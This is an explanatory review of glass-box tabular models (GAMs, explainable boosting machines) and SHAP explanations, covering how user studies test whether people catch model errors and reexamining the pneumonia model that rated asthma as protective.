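# User studies of glass-box tabular models and SHAP for catching model errors

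## Transparent models, SHAP and how error-catching is tested

Interpretable machine learning studies models people can follow. Much of the case for it rests on the claim that someone who can see how a model reaches its predictions will notice when it is wrong. This claim matters a great deal for tabular data, which has one row per patient or customer and one column per feature, such as age, income or blood pressure. Hospitals, banks and insurers keep their records in this form, and models of such data help decide who gets a hospital bed or a loan.

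People can examine such a model in two ways. If it is a glass-box model, they can read its parts (weights, curves or rules), which add up exactly to the prediction. Other models are too complex to read directly, so a separate method has to explain their predictions after training. This is called a post hoc explanation, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is among the most widely used methods for producing one.

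Interpretability could plausibly help people catch errors. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes it as a fit between what a user expects a system to do and what it actually does, and cites evidence that a better fit helps people debug. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) also lists debugging among the uses of the Microsoft software package it introduces. Experiments are needed to test whether this works in practice, but *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found relatively few of them. Such experiments have to measure how many people spot a fault when nobody has told them where it is, which is harder than showing that an expert who already knows its location can point to it on a chart. Researchers therefore often use a planted error, a fault deliberately put into the data, the model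 or the explanation, so that they can score who finds it.

### From weights to curves

The simplest glass-box model here is the sparse linear model, a weighted sum of a small number of features:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a linear model to predict apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side. Their two-feature version starts from a constant and adds 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and 1,000 dollars for each square foot, so anyone with a calculator can reproduce its output. But the form is rigid, because a third bathroom adds as much as the first, and as much to a one-bedroom flat as to a family home.

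A linear model's rigidity can also make its weights misleading. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, then made the effect of body mass index increasingly curved. Even a moderate curve led the linear model to put weight on features that were not used to generate the outcome. Its weights were still easy to read, but they no longer described how the data was generated.

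A generalized additive model, or GAM, loosens the form by giving each feature a curve in place of a weight:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $\beta_0$ a constant, and $f_j$ the curve for feature $j$. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The function $g$, which statisticians call the link, converts the outcome to a scale on which adding makes sense. For a house price it can leave the number alone. For a yes-or-no outcome it cannot, because a probability $p$ has to stay between 0 and 1 while a sum of curves can come out at any number. The usual link for such outcomes is the log-odds:

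$$g(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Running this backwards turns a total score $s$ into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts death from pneumonia. About one patient in ten died, which corresponds to a score of −2.197. Adding 1 to a score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7, which raises the risk from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent for a patient who starts at that baseline, and from 50 per cent to 73 per cent for one who starts at a score of 0. The same rise on one of the model's graphs therefore means a different change in probability for different patients.

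A shape plot graphs one GAM term. The horizontal axis shows the feature's values, and the vertical axis shows how much each value raises or lowers the prediction, in log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes. Caruana and colleagues shift every curve so that it averages zero over the training data. Zero then means an average contribution, and an editor can delete a whole curve without raising or lowering predictions overall. Their curve for age is flat at −0.27 below 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. With every other term at zero, −0.27 and +0.35 correspond to death risks of roughly 8 and 14 per cent.

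Some effects need two features at once. A GA2M adds terms for pairs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

A reader can still inspect a pair term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. The training procedure first builds the best GAM without pairs, then ranks all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they account for, and keeps the top few. The pneumonia data had 46 features, and so 1,035 possible pairs, of which the model kept ten. One of these combined age with cancer. Among patients with cancer, the added risk was highest for the youngest, while among the rest, risk rose with age.

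One reason to limit the number of terms is that the number of possible pairs grows very quickly. Another is that the reader has to look at the graphs, and in this case there were 56.

Most later studies use the version of GA2M in the InterpretML package, which calls it the explainable boosting machine, or EBM. Nori and colleagues describe an algorithm that builds each curve out of many small decision trees. It trains on one feature at a time, in rotation, and takes very small steps so that the order of the features does not matter. The finished curves work as lookup tables. The model finds the patient's value in each table, adds up the entries and applies the link in reverse. In Nori and colleagues' own comparison, the EBM was about as accurate as leading boosted-tree methods. They scored models by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive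 case above a randomly chosen negative one. On a standard income data set, the EBM scored 0.928, level with LightGBM, a boosted-tree method. On credit fraud, it scored 0.975 against 0.981 for XGBoost, another boosted-tree method. All the models ran on default settings, so small gaps in either direction mean little.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that differently configured GAMs can predict about equally well, for instance on demand for shared bicycles, and still produce visibly different plots. Even an easily read curve may therefore have a kink that comes from the training settings rather than the data, and a reader looking for faults has to allow for that.

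### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP leaves the model as it is and divides each prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the rule for dividing it from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had devised it in 1953 to share out a payoff among cooperating players. The features are the players. Let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's average output when only the features in the set $S$ have known values. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

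$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the average output when the value of feature $i$ becomes known. The fraction in front makes the sum an average over every order in which the features could be revealed. The SHAP values for a case and the average prediction $v(\emptyset)$ add up exactly to the model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that no other additive method has it while also giving absent features no credit and never lowering a feature's credit when the model changes to rely on it more.

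With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

A hypothetical risk score gives 2 points for fever and 4 points for being over 65. Half of all patients have a fever, half are over 65, and the two are independent. A second version of the score gives 4 extra points to patients who meet both criteria. The example patient is over 65 and has a fever.

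| Known features | Average score, additive version | Average score, version with interaction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 4 |
| fever | 4 | 6 |
| over 65 | 5 | 7 |
| both | 6 | 10 |

In the additive version, learning about the fever first raises the average from 3 to 4, and learning about it second raises it from 5 to 6. Either way it adds 1 point, so fever has a SHAP value of 1. Age gets 2 in the same way, and adding both values to the average of 3 gives the patient's score of 6. These SHAP values are also the centred GAM terms, which are each feature's points for this patient minus its average points. That is 2 − 1 = 1 for fever and 4 − 2 = 2 for age.

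The match holds for any purely additive model. If unknown features simply take their average contribution, then learning $x_i$ replaces the average of $f_i$ with its actual value and leaves every other term alone. The change is the same in every order, and so

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - E[f_i(x_i)]$$

For a linear model this becomes $w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the form that Lundberg and Lee gave.

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove the general result and state its conditions. SHAP commonly averages over unknown features in one of two ways. Observational SHAP averages over the cases that share the known values. If age and blood pressure are correlated, learning a patient's age also changes the expected blood pressure, and some of the credit for blood pressure goes to age, so the match with the model's curves requires independent features.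 Interventional SHAP draws the unknown features from the whole data set regardless of the known ones, and it recovers the curves even when features are correlated. When Bordt and von Luxburg trained a GAM without pair terms and ran the standard SHAP software on it, the SHAP values fell almost exactly on the model's own curve. The match also holds only on the scale where the model is additive. On the probability scale, the features of even an additive model interact, because the conversion from log-odds is nonlinear.

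The match fails when features interact. In the second version of the risk score, fever adds 2 points to the average score if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is their mean, 2.5. For a younger patient with the same fever, it adds 2 and 1, so the SHAP value is 1.5. No single curve for fever can give both values. Bordt and von Luxburg show that they differ because a SHAP value includes the feature's own effect, half of every pair effect it takes part in, a third of every three-way effect, and so on.

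Splitting a pair effect between its two features can even hide a feature that matters. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently, and the model is $a - 2ab$. When both are +1, the prediction is −1, and switching $a$ to −1 would turn it into +1. But the SHAP value of $a$ is zero, because its own effect of +1 cancels its half of the pair effect, which is −1. Someone looking for errors would take that zero to mean that $a$ did not matter.

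Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) give a less artificial example in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*. They trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict who survived the *Titanic*, and asked why it gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96 per cent chance. With his sex already taken into account, adding his second-class ticket to the explanation before his age lowered the prediction by about 7 percentage points, while adding it after his age raised the prediction by 48. SHAP averages over all the orders, which gives the ticket a contribution of 24 points. That figure is correct under the formula, but a reader cannot tell from it that the ticket mattered differently for children than for adults.

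Lundberg and colleagues partly address this with SHAP interaction values, which report pair effects separately from each feature's own effect. Enouen and Liu (2025) still conclude in *InstaSHAP* that SHAP shares the main weakness of GAMs, a limited ability to represent what a complex model does. The plots of a GAM without pair terms leave nothing out, because the model cannot contain interactions, whereas SHAP's single number per feature blurs interactions that the model does use. An experiment in which data scientists look for faults with either an EBM or SHAP may therefore be comparing two models as well as two displays.

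### What a reader of SHAP sees

SHAP produces one number per feature per case, which can mean millions of numbers for a hospital data set. The software turns them into charts, three of which appear repeatedly in user studies.

A global SHAP bar chart has one bar per feature, whose length is the feature's mean absolute SHAP value. The chart ranks features adequately but hides much of the information useful for finding errors. The bars don't show direction, so they would not reveal that a pneumonia model predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. They also combine the size of an effect with how common it is. In a mortality model that Lundberg and colleagues trained on 14,407 people, some medical measurements had short bars but dominated the prediction for a few people. Lundberg and colleagues therefore recommend a fuller chart with one dot per person.

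The dependence plot is the closest SHAP equivalent of a shape plot. Each dot is one case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical. For an additive model, the dots trace the GAM curve. Where features interact, the dots above a single value spread out vertically. In the mortality model, a systolic blood pressure of 180 raised predicted risk more in younger people than in older people. A reader who does not know about interactions might mistake the spread for noise.

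A force plot explains one prediction. It starts from the base value, which is the average prediction, and lays the SHAP values end to end along a line until they reach the model's output. Red segments push the prediction up and blue ones push it down. The plot suits someone deciding a single case, but it doesn't show how the model treats anybody else.

### Three kinds of error

"Detecting errors" often means different things in different studies. In some, the error is a fault in the data that shows up as an odd curve. Caruana and colleagues found a natural example in their pneumonia records. The shape plot for heart rate showed high risk at very low and very high rates, and no variation between 40 and 120. When they checked the records, they found no patient with a rate in that range. Ninety-one per cent had a recorded heart rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed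 it was normal. To catch such a fault, a reader has to look at the model as a whole and know what the curve should look like.

The people who caught this error had built the model. Lundberg and colleagues were in a similar position when they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through a hospital's records. The model's overall error did not reveal the swap, but a chart that used SHAP to divide the error among features clearly showed when it began. Because they had planted the fault and knew which feature to plot, their demonstration shows that the fault was visible, but not how many other people would have seen it.

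Inspecting a model may not reveal a wrong prediction for a single case, because every part of the model may look reasonable. For example, a price of $350,000 per bathroom is tolerable for ordinary apartments but badly wrong for one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. To catch the error, the reader has to notice that the apartment is unusual and then work out how the model handles it. Studying the weights helps only if it does not distract the reader from the apartment itself.

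Some explanations make no sense, however good the model is. An experimenter can create one by showing the SHAP values of one case with another, but real methods produce contradictions without tampering. For the boy on the *Titanic*, Gosiewska and Biecek also ran LIME, a post hoc method that fits a small linear model around the case. In the LIME explanation, his age lowered his predicted chance of survival and his sex raised it. SHAP gave both features the opposite effect, for the same model and the same prediction. The literature calls it overtrust when a reader accepts whichever explanation is shown, despite available evidence that should have raised doubts.

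The remedy also depends on the task. In the heart-rate case it is to clean the data, for the three-bathroom flat it is to override the model, and when an explanation contradicts what the reader knows, it is to reject the explanation. Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others, because a doctor who would always notice a strange curve may not see any curve while deciding about a patient.

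### What experimenters measure

The most direct measure is the detection rate, the share of participants who find the error. It depends heavily on the question. Participants asked "Does the heart-rate curve look plausible?" are told where to look, whereas those asked "Is anything wrong with this model?" must search for the error themselves. Studies also need a faultless model for comparison, since a participant who objects to everything will catch every error.

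Where the model predicts a number, experimenters can measure behaviour without asking about errors at all. Write $m$ for the model's prediction and $u_a$ for the participant's own final estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues define the deviation as

$$|m - u_a|$$

A small deviation from the model is good on ordinary cases, where the model is usually more accurate than the person, but a large one is good when the model is badly wrong, provided the participant moves in the right direction. The absolute value does not record that direction, and the last experiment used the signed difference $u_a - m$ instead.

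Simulation error measures understanding. The participant guesses what the model will predict before seeing the answer, and the error is the gap between that guess $u_m$ and the prediction:

$$|m - u_m|$$

Weight of advice measures how far the model changes someone's mind. The participant gives a first estimate $u_1$, sees the model's prediction and then gives a final estimate $u_2$:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

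Someone who first estimates 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of 1.2 million and settles on 1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Adopting the model's figure gives 1, and ignoring it gives 0. Weight of advice can distinguish someone who started far from the prediction and moved to it from someone who agreed with it from the start, whereas deviation treats them alike. However, the formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, so the authors had to leave such cases out. Someone who moves away from the prediction after seeing it, from 800,000 to 600,000 dollars, also scores 0.5.

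Self-rated trust is the easiest measure to collect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust on a five-point scale, from confident that the model was wrong to confident that it was right. Other researchers ask how hard a display is to use. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024), for example, relates the visual features of curves to the mental effort needed to read them.

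These measures do not rise and fall together, so a study that measures only understanding can reach a different conclusion about transparency from one that measures only correction. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw a two-feature model with its weights were the best at predicting its output. They also rated their confidence in it a quarter of a point higher on the scale than people who saw only the output of an eight-feature model, but the two groups followed the predictions equally closely on ordinary apartments. On the most unusual apartment, people who could see a model's weights corrected its price less than people who could not.

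Even with a good measure of detection, a study needs a comparison group that sees the same cases and predictions without an explanation. If 40 per cent of participants catch an error when shown a SHAP chart, the chart may have helped, or the prediction may have been so absurd that 60 per cent would have caught it without the chart. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the cases and predictions the same and varied only how the model was presented.

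They also ran an arm with no model, which tests whether seeing a prediction, explained or not, pulls people towards the model's error. People with a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one. But for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced, people without the model came closer to the sale price.

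## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh decided against using their most accurate model on pneumonia patients, because a less accurate model that they could read had revealed a dangerous pattern in which asthma appeared protective. Caruana and colleagues introduced their own pneumonia model with this story in 2015, and it became the standard example of a glass-box model exposing an error. The 2015 account can be compared with papers the researchers wrote during the original project.

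### Which patients could stay at home

In the Cost-Effective Health Care project, pneumonia researchers and machine-learning specialists from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) cites an average cost for hospital care 18 to 28 times that of home care. Hospitals are also risky for people with weak immune systems, so treating low-risk patients at home could save money and protect health.

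Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) report in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that the project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1 per cent among the patients the model called low-risk. Ideally, a doctor could work out the prediction on a piece of paper.

The researchers used two datasets. The larger one covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The models predicted which of these patients would die, and about 11 per cent did. The smaller one covered 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some treated in hospital and some at home. For the smaller set, the models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for an emergency such as respiratory failure.

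Caruana and colleagues recall that a neural net beat logistic regression on two data sets, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 against 0.77 on one and a lead of about 0.02 on the other. The larger gap seems to come from the smaller data set, for which Cooper and colleagues reported 0.863 and 0.774 in 2005. That gap makes logistic regression look worse than it needed to be, because it scored 0.828 when trained on 1,200 patients and dropped to 0.774 only when trained on all 1,601 cases. Cooper and colleagues suggest that their method of selecting variables may have caused the drop. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the neural net.

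The models' results were even closer on the larger set. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models by their error rate, the share of predicted survivors who died. When each model labelled between 10 and 60 per cent of patients as survivors, the error rates differed by no more than one percentage point.

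The asthma pattern probably comes from the larger dataset, where Caruana and colleagues found it again in 2015. The smaller dataset counted intensive care for respiratory failure as a bad outcome even if the patient fully recovered, so intensive treatment would have done less to make asthma look safe. If the pattern did come from the larger dataset, the researchers gave up about 0.02 of accuracy there by choosing a readable model, not the 0.09 usually associated with the story.

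### The asthma rule and the choice of logistic regression

One of the competing methods learned rules from the records. A typical rule predicted low risk for a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. On one of the data sets, the program produced this:

$$\text{HasAsthma}(x) \Rightarrow \text{LowerRisk}(x)$$

The rule meant that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, says that the modellers took the rule to the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals would have admitted most of these patients immediately, possibly to intensive care. People with asthma also watch their breathing and tend to seek help sooner.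 Early and aggressive treatment could have lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

A model that had learned this pattern might advise doctors to send patients with asthma home without the treatment that had kept such patients alive. The researchers assumed that the neural net had learned it too. Caruana and colleagues list several ways the team could have repaired the net, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. But the team worried about errors that nobody had found. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially vigorous care, and the net might have learned to treat pregnancy as protective.

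Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see its negative weight for asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. The team therefore decided to use only models they could read, and chose logistic regression.

This story does not appear in the project's own papers. Ambrosino and colleagues list asthma among their patient attributes, but neither of the two rules they print as examples mentions it. The 1997 paper lists asthma as one of 46 variables and reports no finding about it. It does call the "black-box nature" of neural nets a weakness, because a trained net is difficult to inspect or correct. The 2005 paper does not discuss asthma in its results, and it recommends pursuing the highest possible predictive performance. In its test data, the neural net would have sent 394 of 686 patients home, while doctors sent 280 home. Five patients in each group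 had a dire outcome. The paper estimated that following the net's advice nationwide could save almost 1.5 billion dollars a year, but called the analysis preliminary.

The account of the rule and of the decision it prompted therefore rests on what Caruana, a co-author of both Cooper papers, wrote two decades later. Its absence from the earlier papers is only weak evidence against it, because none of them was meant to record the team's meetings. The 1995 paper presents a method for learning rules, the 1997 paper compares models, and the 2005 paper looks for the best predictor and estimates what its use would save. The papers also report that the rule-based models on the larger data set contained between 90 and 427 rules each, which Caruana's account leaves out. Whoever noticed the asthma rule may therefore have picked it out of a long list.

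In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) used the same 14,199 records to derive a rule for doctors that sorts patients into five classes. The rule uses 20 facts about the patient and is based on a logistic regression.

### A true pattern that gives bad advice

The asthma rule is an example of confounding by treatment. Doctors choose a treatment partly by looking at the patient's condition, and the treatment then affects the outcome. Let $x$ be what the model knows about a patient and $t$ the treatment, which could be home care, an ordinary ward or intensive care. Then

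$$P(\text{death} \mid x) = \sum_t P(t \mid x)\,P(\text{death} \mid x, t)$$

A model trained on hospital records estimates a patient's risk of death under the treatment that similar patients usually get. Suppose that patients with asthma have a 20 per cent risk of death at home, 14 per cent on a ward and 6 per cent in intensive care, and that doctors send four in five of them to intensive care and the rest to a ward. Their overall risk is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 14 = 7.6 per cent. If 10 per cent of other patients die, asthma looks protective.

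The 7.6 per cent figure is right for some purposes. Caruana gives the example of an insurer forecasting deaths so it can set money aside. The insurer expects hospitals to go on treating asthma as they do now, so leaving the pattern out would make its forecasts worse. A doctor deciding whether to send the patient home needs the 20 per cent figure instead. The larger data set could not supply that kind of figure for asthma or anything else, because every patient in it had been in hospital. More records of the same kind would not have helped. Testing on held-out patients would not have helped either, because their doctors had treated them in the same way, and a model that predicts low risk for asthma therefore scores better on the test.

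The Pittsburgh researchers understood the general problem. Ambrosino and colleagues warn that a model built on inpatients assumes that patients with a very low death rate would do just as well at home. The 1997 paper states the same assumption and explains why the ideal experiment, randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, would be unethical. The smaller data set did include people treated at home, but 132 of the 394 patients whom the neural net would have sent home had been in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how those 132 would have fared at home.

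The researchers did not need a readable model to know that their predictions might fail outside hospital. But the asthma rule showed which patients that general warning applied to, and a doctor could act on that.

### The model of 2015

Caruana and colleagues reused the 14,199 records and their original split into 9,847 training cases and 4,352 test cases. Their GA2M, with 46 features and 56 terms, reached an area under the curve of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for a boosted-tree method. Some of the gain over logistic regression came from the GA2M's ability to fit curves. When the researchers replaced continuous measurements such as age with the ranges that medical experts had drawn up for the logistic regression, the GA2M's area under the curve fell by about 0.01.

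The asthma pattern was still there, now with its own graph. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also looked suspicious, because both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, got care earlier or got more of it. They proposed deleting or redrawing both terms if further investigation confirmed this. By 2017 Caruana also counted heart disease among the suspect terms, and a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, added obstructed airways. In the 2017 account he still wrote that he and his colleagues "assume" these are true patterns in the data, which falls short of having checked the treatment records.

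The heart-rate graph was empty between 40 and 120, which revealed how the data were coded. A footnote in the 1997 paper had already explained that the database stored both normal and unmentioned values as zero. Caruana and colleagues describe the gap as a surprising discovery, which suggests that the footnote had been forgotten. The graph was still useful, because a user of the model would see the gap without having to know about an 18-year-old footnote.

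The coding also creates a problem that editing the asthma term would not fix. If a hospital entered a patient's real heart rate of 80, the model would use a part of the curve where the training data had no patients. Blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, is coded the same way. Most patients have a value of zero, and the model lowers their risk. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well, so the term partly reflects a doctor's first impression.

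### Repairing the asthma term

An editor can change one term of the model and leave the rest alone. Suppose that the learned asthma term adds −0.3 to the score of a patient who has asthma. (The figure is illustrative.) For someone whose other terms cancel out, the score is the baseline of −2.197 plus −0.3, and the predicted risk is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2.497}} \approx 0.076$$

Deleting the term returns this patient's predicted risk to 10 per cent, and changing it to +0.3 gives 13.0 per cent. The table also includes a healthier patient, whose score without the asthma term is −4.5.

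| Asthma term | Risk for a patient at the baseline | Risk for a healthier patient |
|---|---|---|
| as learned (−0.3) | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| deleted (0) | 10.0% | 1.1% |
| redrawn (+0.3) | 13.0% | 1.5% |

If a hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 1 per cent, it would send the healthier patient home under the original model but keep the patient in under either repaired model.

Deleting the term is the more cautious edit. The asthma entry then no longer lowers anyone's predicted risk, but the model still doesn't reflect the doctors' view that asthma is dangerous. Redrawing the term can reflect that view, but someone has to choose the number. It can't be estimated from the hospital records, for the reason given above, and the right number would score worse on the test set. The choice also depends on why asthmatic patients did well. If intensive care saved them, the benefit disappears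 when they stay at home, but some of it might remain if they did well because they came in early.

Redrawing the term also changes the model's average score. Moving it from −0.3 to +0.3 for a tenth of the patients raises the average by 0.06, so the editor has to lower the model's constant by the same amount to compensate. Deleting the term requires no correction because each term averages zero before editing.

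Caruana and colleagues mention dropping asthma from the data and retraining as a possible repair for the neural net, but they warn that adding or removing a feature changes the graphs of other features correlated with it. Without an asthma column, the model could attribute part of asthma's apparent protective effect to wheezing or chronic lung disease.

In this data set, the pattern could survive completely. The 1997 list of variables includes a count of how many of ten diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. Write $n$ for the count and $d_1, \dots, d_9$ for the other nine diseases, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Asthma is then whatever the other nine leave over, and an asthma effect of size $a$ can take another form:

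$$a \cdot \text{asthma} = a\,n - a\,d_1 - \dots - a\,d_9$$

The right-hand side is a GAM, with a straight line for the count and a fixed step for each of the other diseases. A GAM retrained without the asthma column could therefore give every patient exactly the same prediction as before, with no graph labelled asthma. Training might not arrive at this solution, but the accuracy score would not penalize it.

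The same equation makes the original model harder to interpret. In the 2015 graphs, patients with no other disease have a lower risk than those with one. Asthma on its own raises a patient's disease count from zero to one, so its total effect on the prediction is the asthma term plus the effect of that increase in the count. Deleting the asthma graph removes only the asthma term.

By *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana was advising modellers to keep such potentially offending features in the model. In the later talk, he recommends training on everything, letting the model become as biased as it can, and only then deleting or editing terms. This keeps as much of the asthma pattern as possible in the asthma graph, where a reader can find it, though some of it may still end up elsewhere because the disease count is also in the model.

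### How much the case proves

No one reports seeing the neural net make the asthma error. Caruana and colleagues reasoned that if the rules contained the pattern, the more accurate net had "certainly" learned it too, and in 2017 Caruana wrote that they were "pretty sure". This is a reasonable guess, since the pattern is in the data and improves accuracy. The researchers could easily have checked it by giving the net the same patients twice, once with asthma marked yes and once marked no, and comparing the predictions. They could have repeated this for every yes-or-no feature without understanding the net's 600 or so weights. This test would not reveal every effect of combined features, but pregnancy would have been simple to test if the data had recorded it.

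The explanation of the pattern is also less certain than the pattern itself. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues wrote that asthmatic patients usually went directly to intensive care, but they gave no counts. In the 2017 version, the doctors inferred this at a meeting, and intensive care was only a possibility. The coding footnote suggests another contributor, because "no asthma" in the larger data set also covers patients whose records did not mention asthma. If staff took less complete histories from patients who arrived confused or unconscious, some of the sickest asthmatic patients would have entered the data as non-asthmatic, making asthma look safer than it was. Nobody has shown that this happened. The graph does not show what caused an odd term, so a reader who sees one still has to work that out.

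The model's builders read the 2015 graphs themselves. They already knew about the asthma effect, so the graphs confirmed it. Their discovery that chronic lung disease and chest pain also lowered the predicted risk was new, but they knew from the asthma case to look for serious conditions with this effect. Clinicians from outside the team have since inspected models of this type, and researchers have shown the pneumonia graphs to language models.

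Even these expert readers may have missed something. The 1997 and 2015 feature lists both have 46 entries and differ in only two. The 1997 list has pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause, where the 2015 list has a "history of chest pain". The 2015 list also replaces systolic blood pressure with diastolic, although one of the example rules that Ambrosino and colleagues learned from the same hospital records uses the systolic figure.

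If the older labels are correct, the theory that chest-pain patients were already under medical care explained the wrong variable. Caruana and colleagues would also have judged the blood-pressure curve against the normal diastolic range of 60 to 80 and found nothing wrong, because low blood pressure is dangerous on either measure and the curve would look sensible under both labels. Reading a shape plot can expose a relationship that contradicts medical knowledge, as with asthma, but it is a poor way to catch a mistake that leaves the curve plausible.

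Caruana and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that they found what they already knew. They argued that even if the asthma problem could be repaired in a neural net, the owners of an unreadable model cannot tell what else needs repair. Their evidence is the suspicions about chest pain and lung disease, which on this view matter more than the asthma finding. The rule-based system had not produced rules about chest pain or heart disease in the 1990s, so the team could not have learned of those patterns from it.

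The reply shows that reading a GA2M can raise suspicions that its readers did not have before. It also weakens the original inference from the rules to the neural net, because it shows that two models of the same patients can reveal different patterns. But a suspicion is only useful if it is correct, and without treatment records for the chest-pain patients, we cannot tell whether Caruana and colleagues caught two more errors or were about to delete two useful terms. There is also no count of the faults they looked at and missed.

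Reading every graph is impractical for the second model in the 2015 paper, which predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its 3,956 features produce 4,456 terms, so a reader who spent one minute on each graph would need more than 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead examined three patients and showed the six terms that raised each one's risk the most. They reasoned that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient.

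That display helps a doctor see why a patient is at high risk. For two of the three patients, the graphs pointed to repeated hospital stays and aggressive chemotherapy. The display is much less suited to finding another error like the asthma rule, which was dangerous because it lowered the predicted risk. A list that starts with the terms that raise risk the most would put the asthma term near the bottom.

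## Clinicians and data scientists inspecting and editing additive models

The people who found the odd curves in the pneumonia model had built it themselves. A hospital that adopts a glass-box model would depend on other people to read the curves, and many of them have never seen a shape plot. They first have to work out how a curve affects the predictions, and then judge whether the model should behave that way. Studies with doctors and data scientists suggest that the second step is much harder.

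### Reading the plots

*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested twelve doctors from the anaesthesia and intensive-care department of University Hospital Münster in Germany. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents. Their only training was a ten-minute video.

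The doctors reviewed parts of a GA2M that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay. The researchers had trained it on 14,681 stays at a Boston hospital, using the mean and standard deviation of 17 measurements such as heart rate and blood pH. The model had 34 single-feature terms and 34 pair terms, from which the researchers chose eight. Four fitted medical knowledge and four clearly contradicted it. The model had learned the contradictions from the records, and nobody had planted them.

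For each plot, the doctors read off the risk for a given value and found a value that produced a given risk. They then judged three to five yes-or-no statements, such as whether a respiratory rate of 35 breaths a minute carried a lower risk than a rate of 30. They answered 91 per cent of the reading questions and 83 per cent of the statements correctly. Specialists did best, with 100 and 89 per cent, and residents worst, with 84 and 78 per cent. Guessing would get half the statements right, so if the doctors guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about two answers in three. Yet their median rating of how sure they were that they understood a plot was "certain", and Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand these plots.

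Doctors had the most trouble reading values from curves for standard deviations, such as how much a patient's oxygen saturation had varied over two days. In written comments, they complained most often about heat maps with barely visible differences in colour and about curves that jumped up and down with small changes in the input. They also mentioned steps too narrow to find with the mouse and strange behaviour at very high or low values. The colours were faint partly because the researchers had drawn single-feature and pair terms on the same risk scale. The doctors were about as accurate in reading plots that contradicted medical knowledge as in reading the others.

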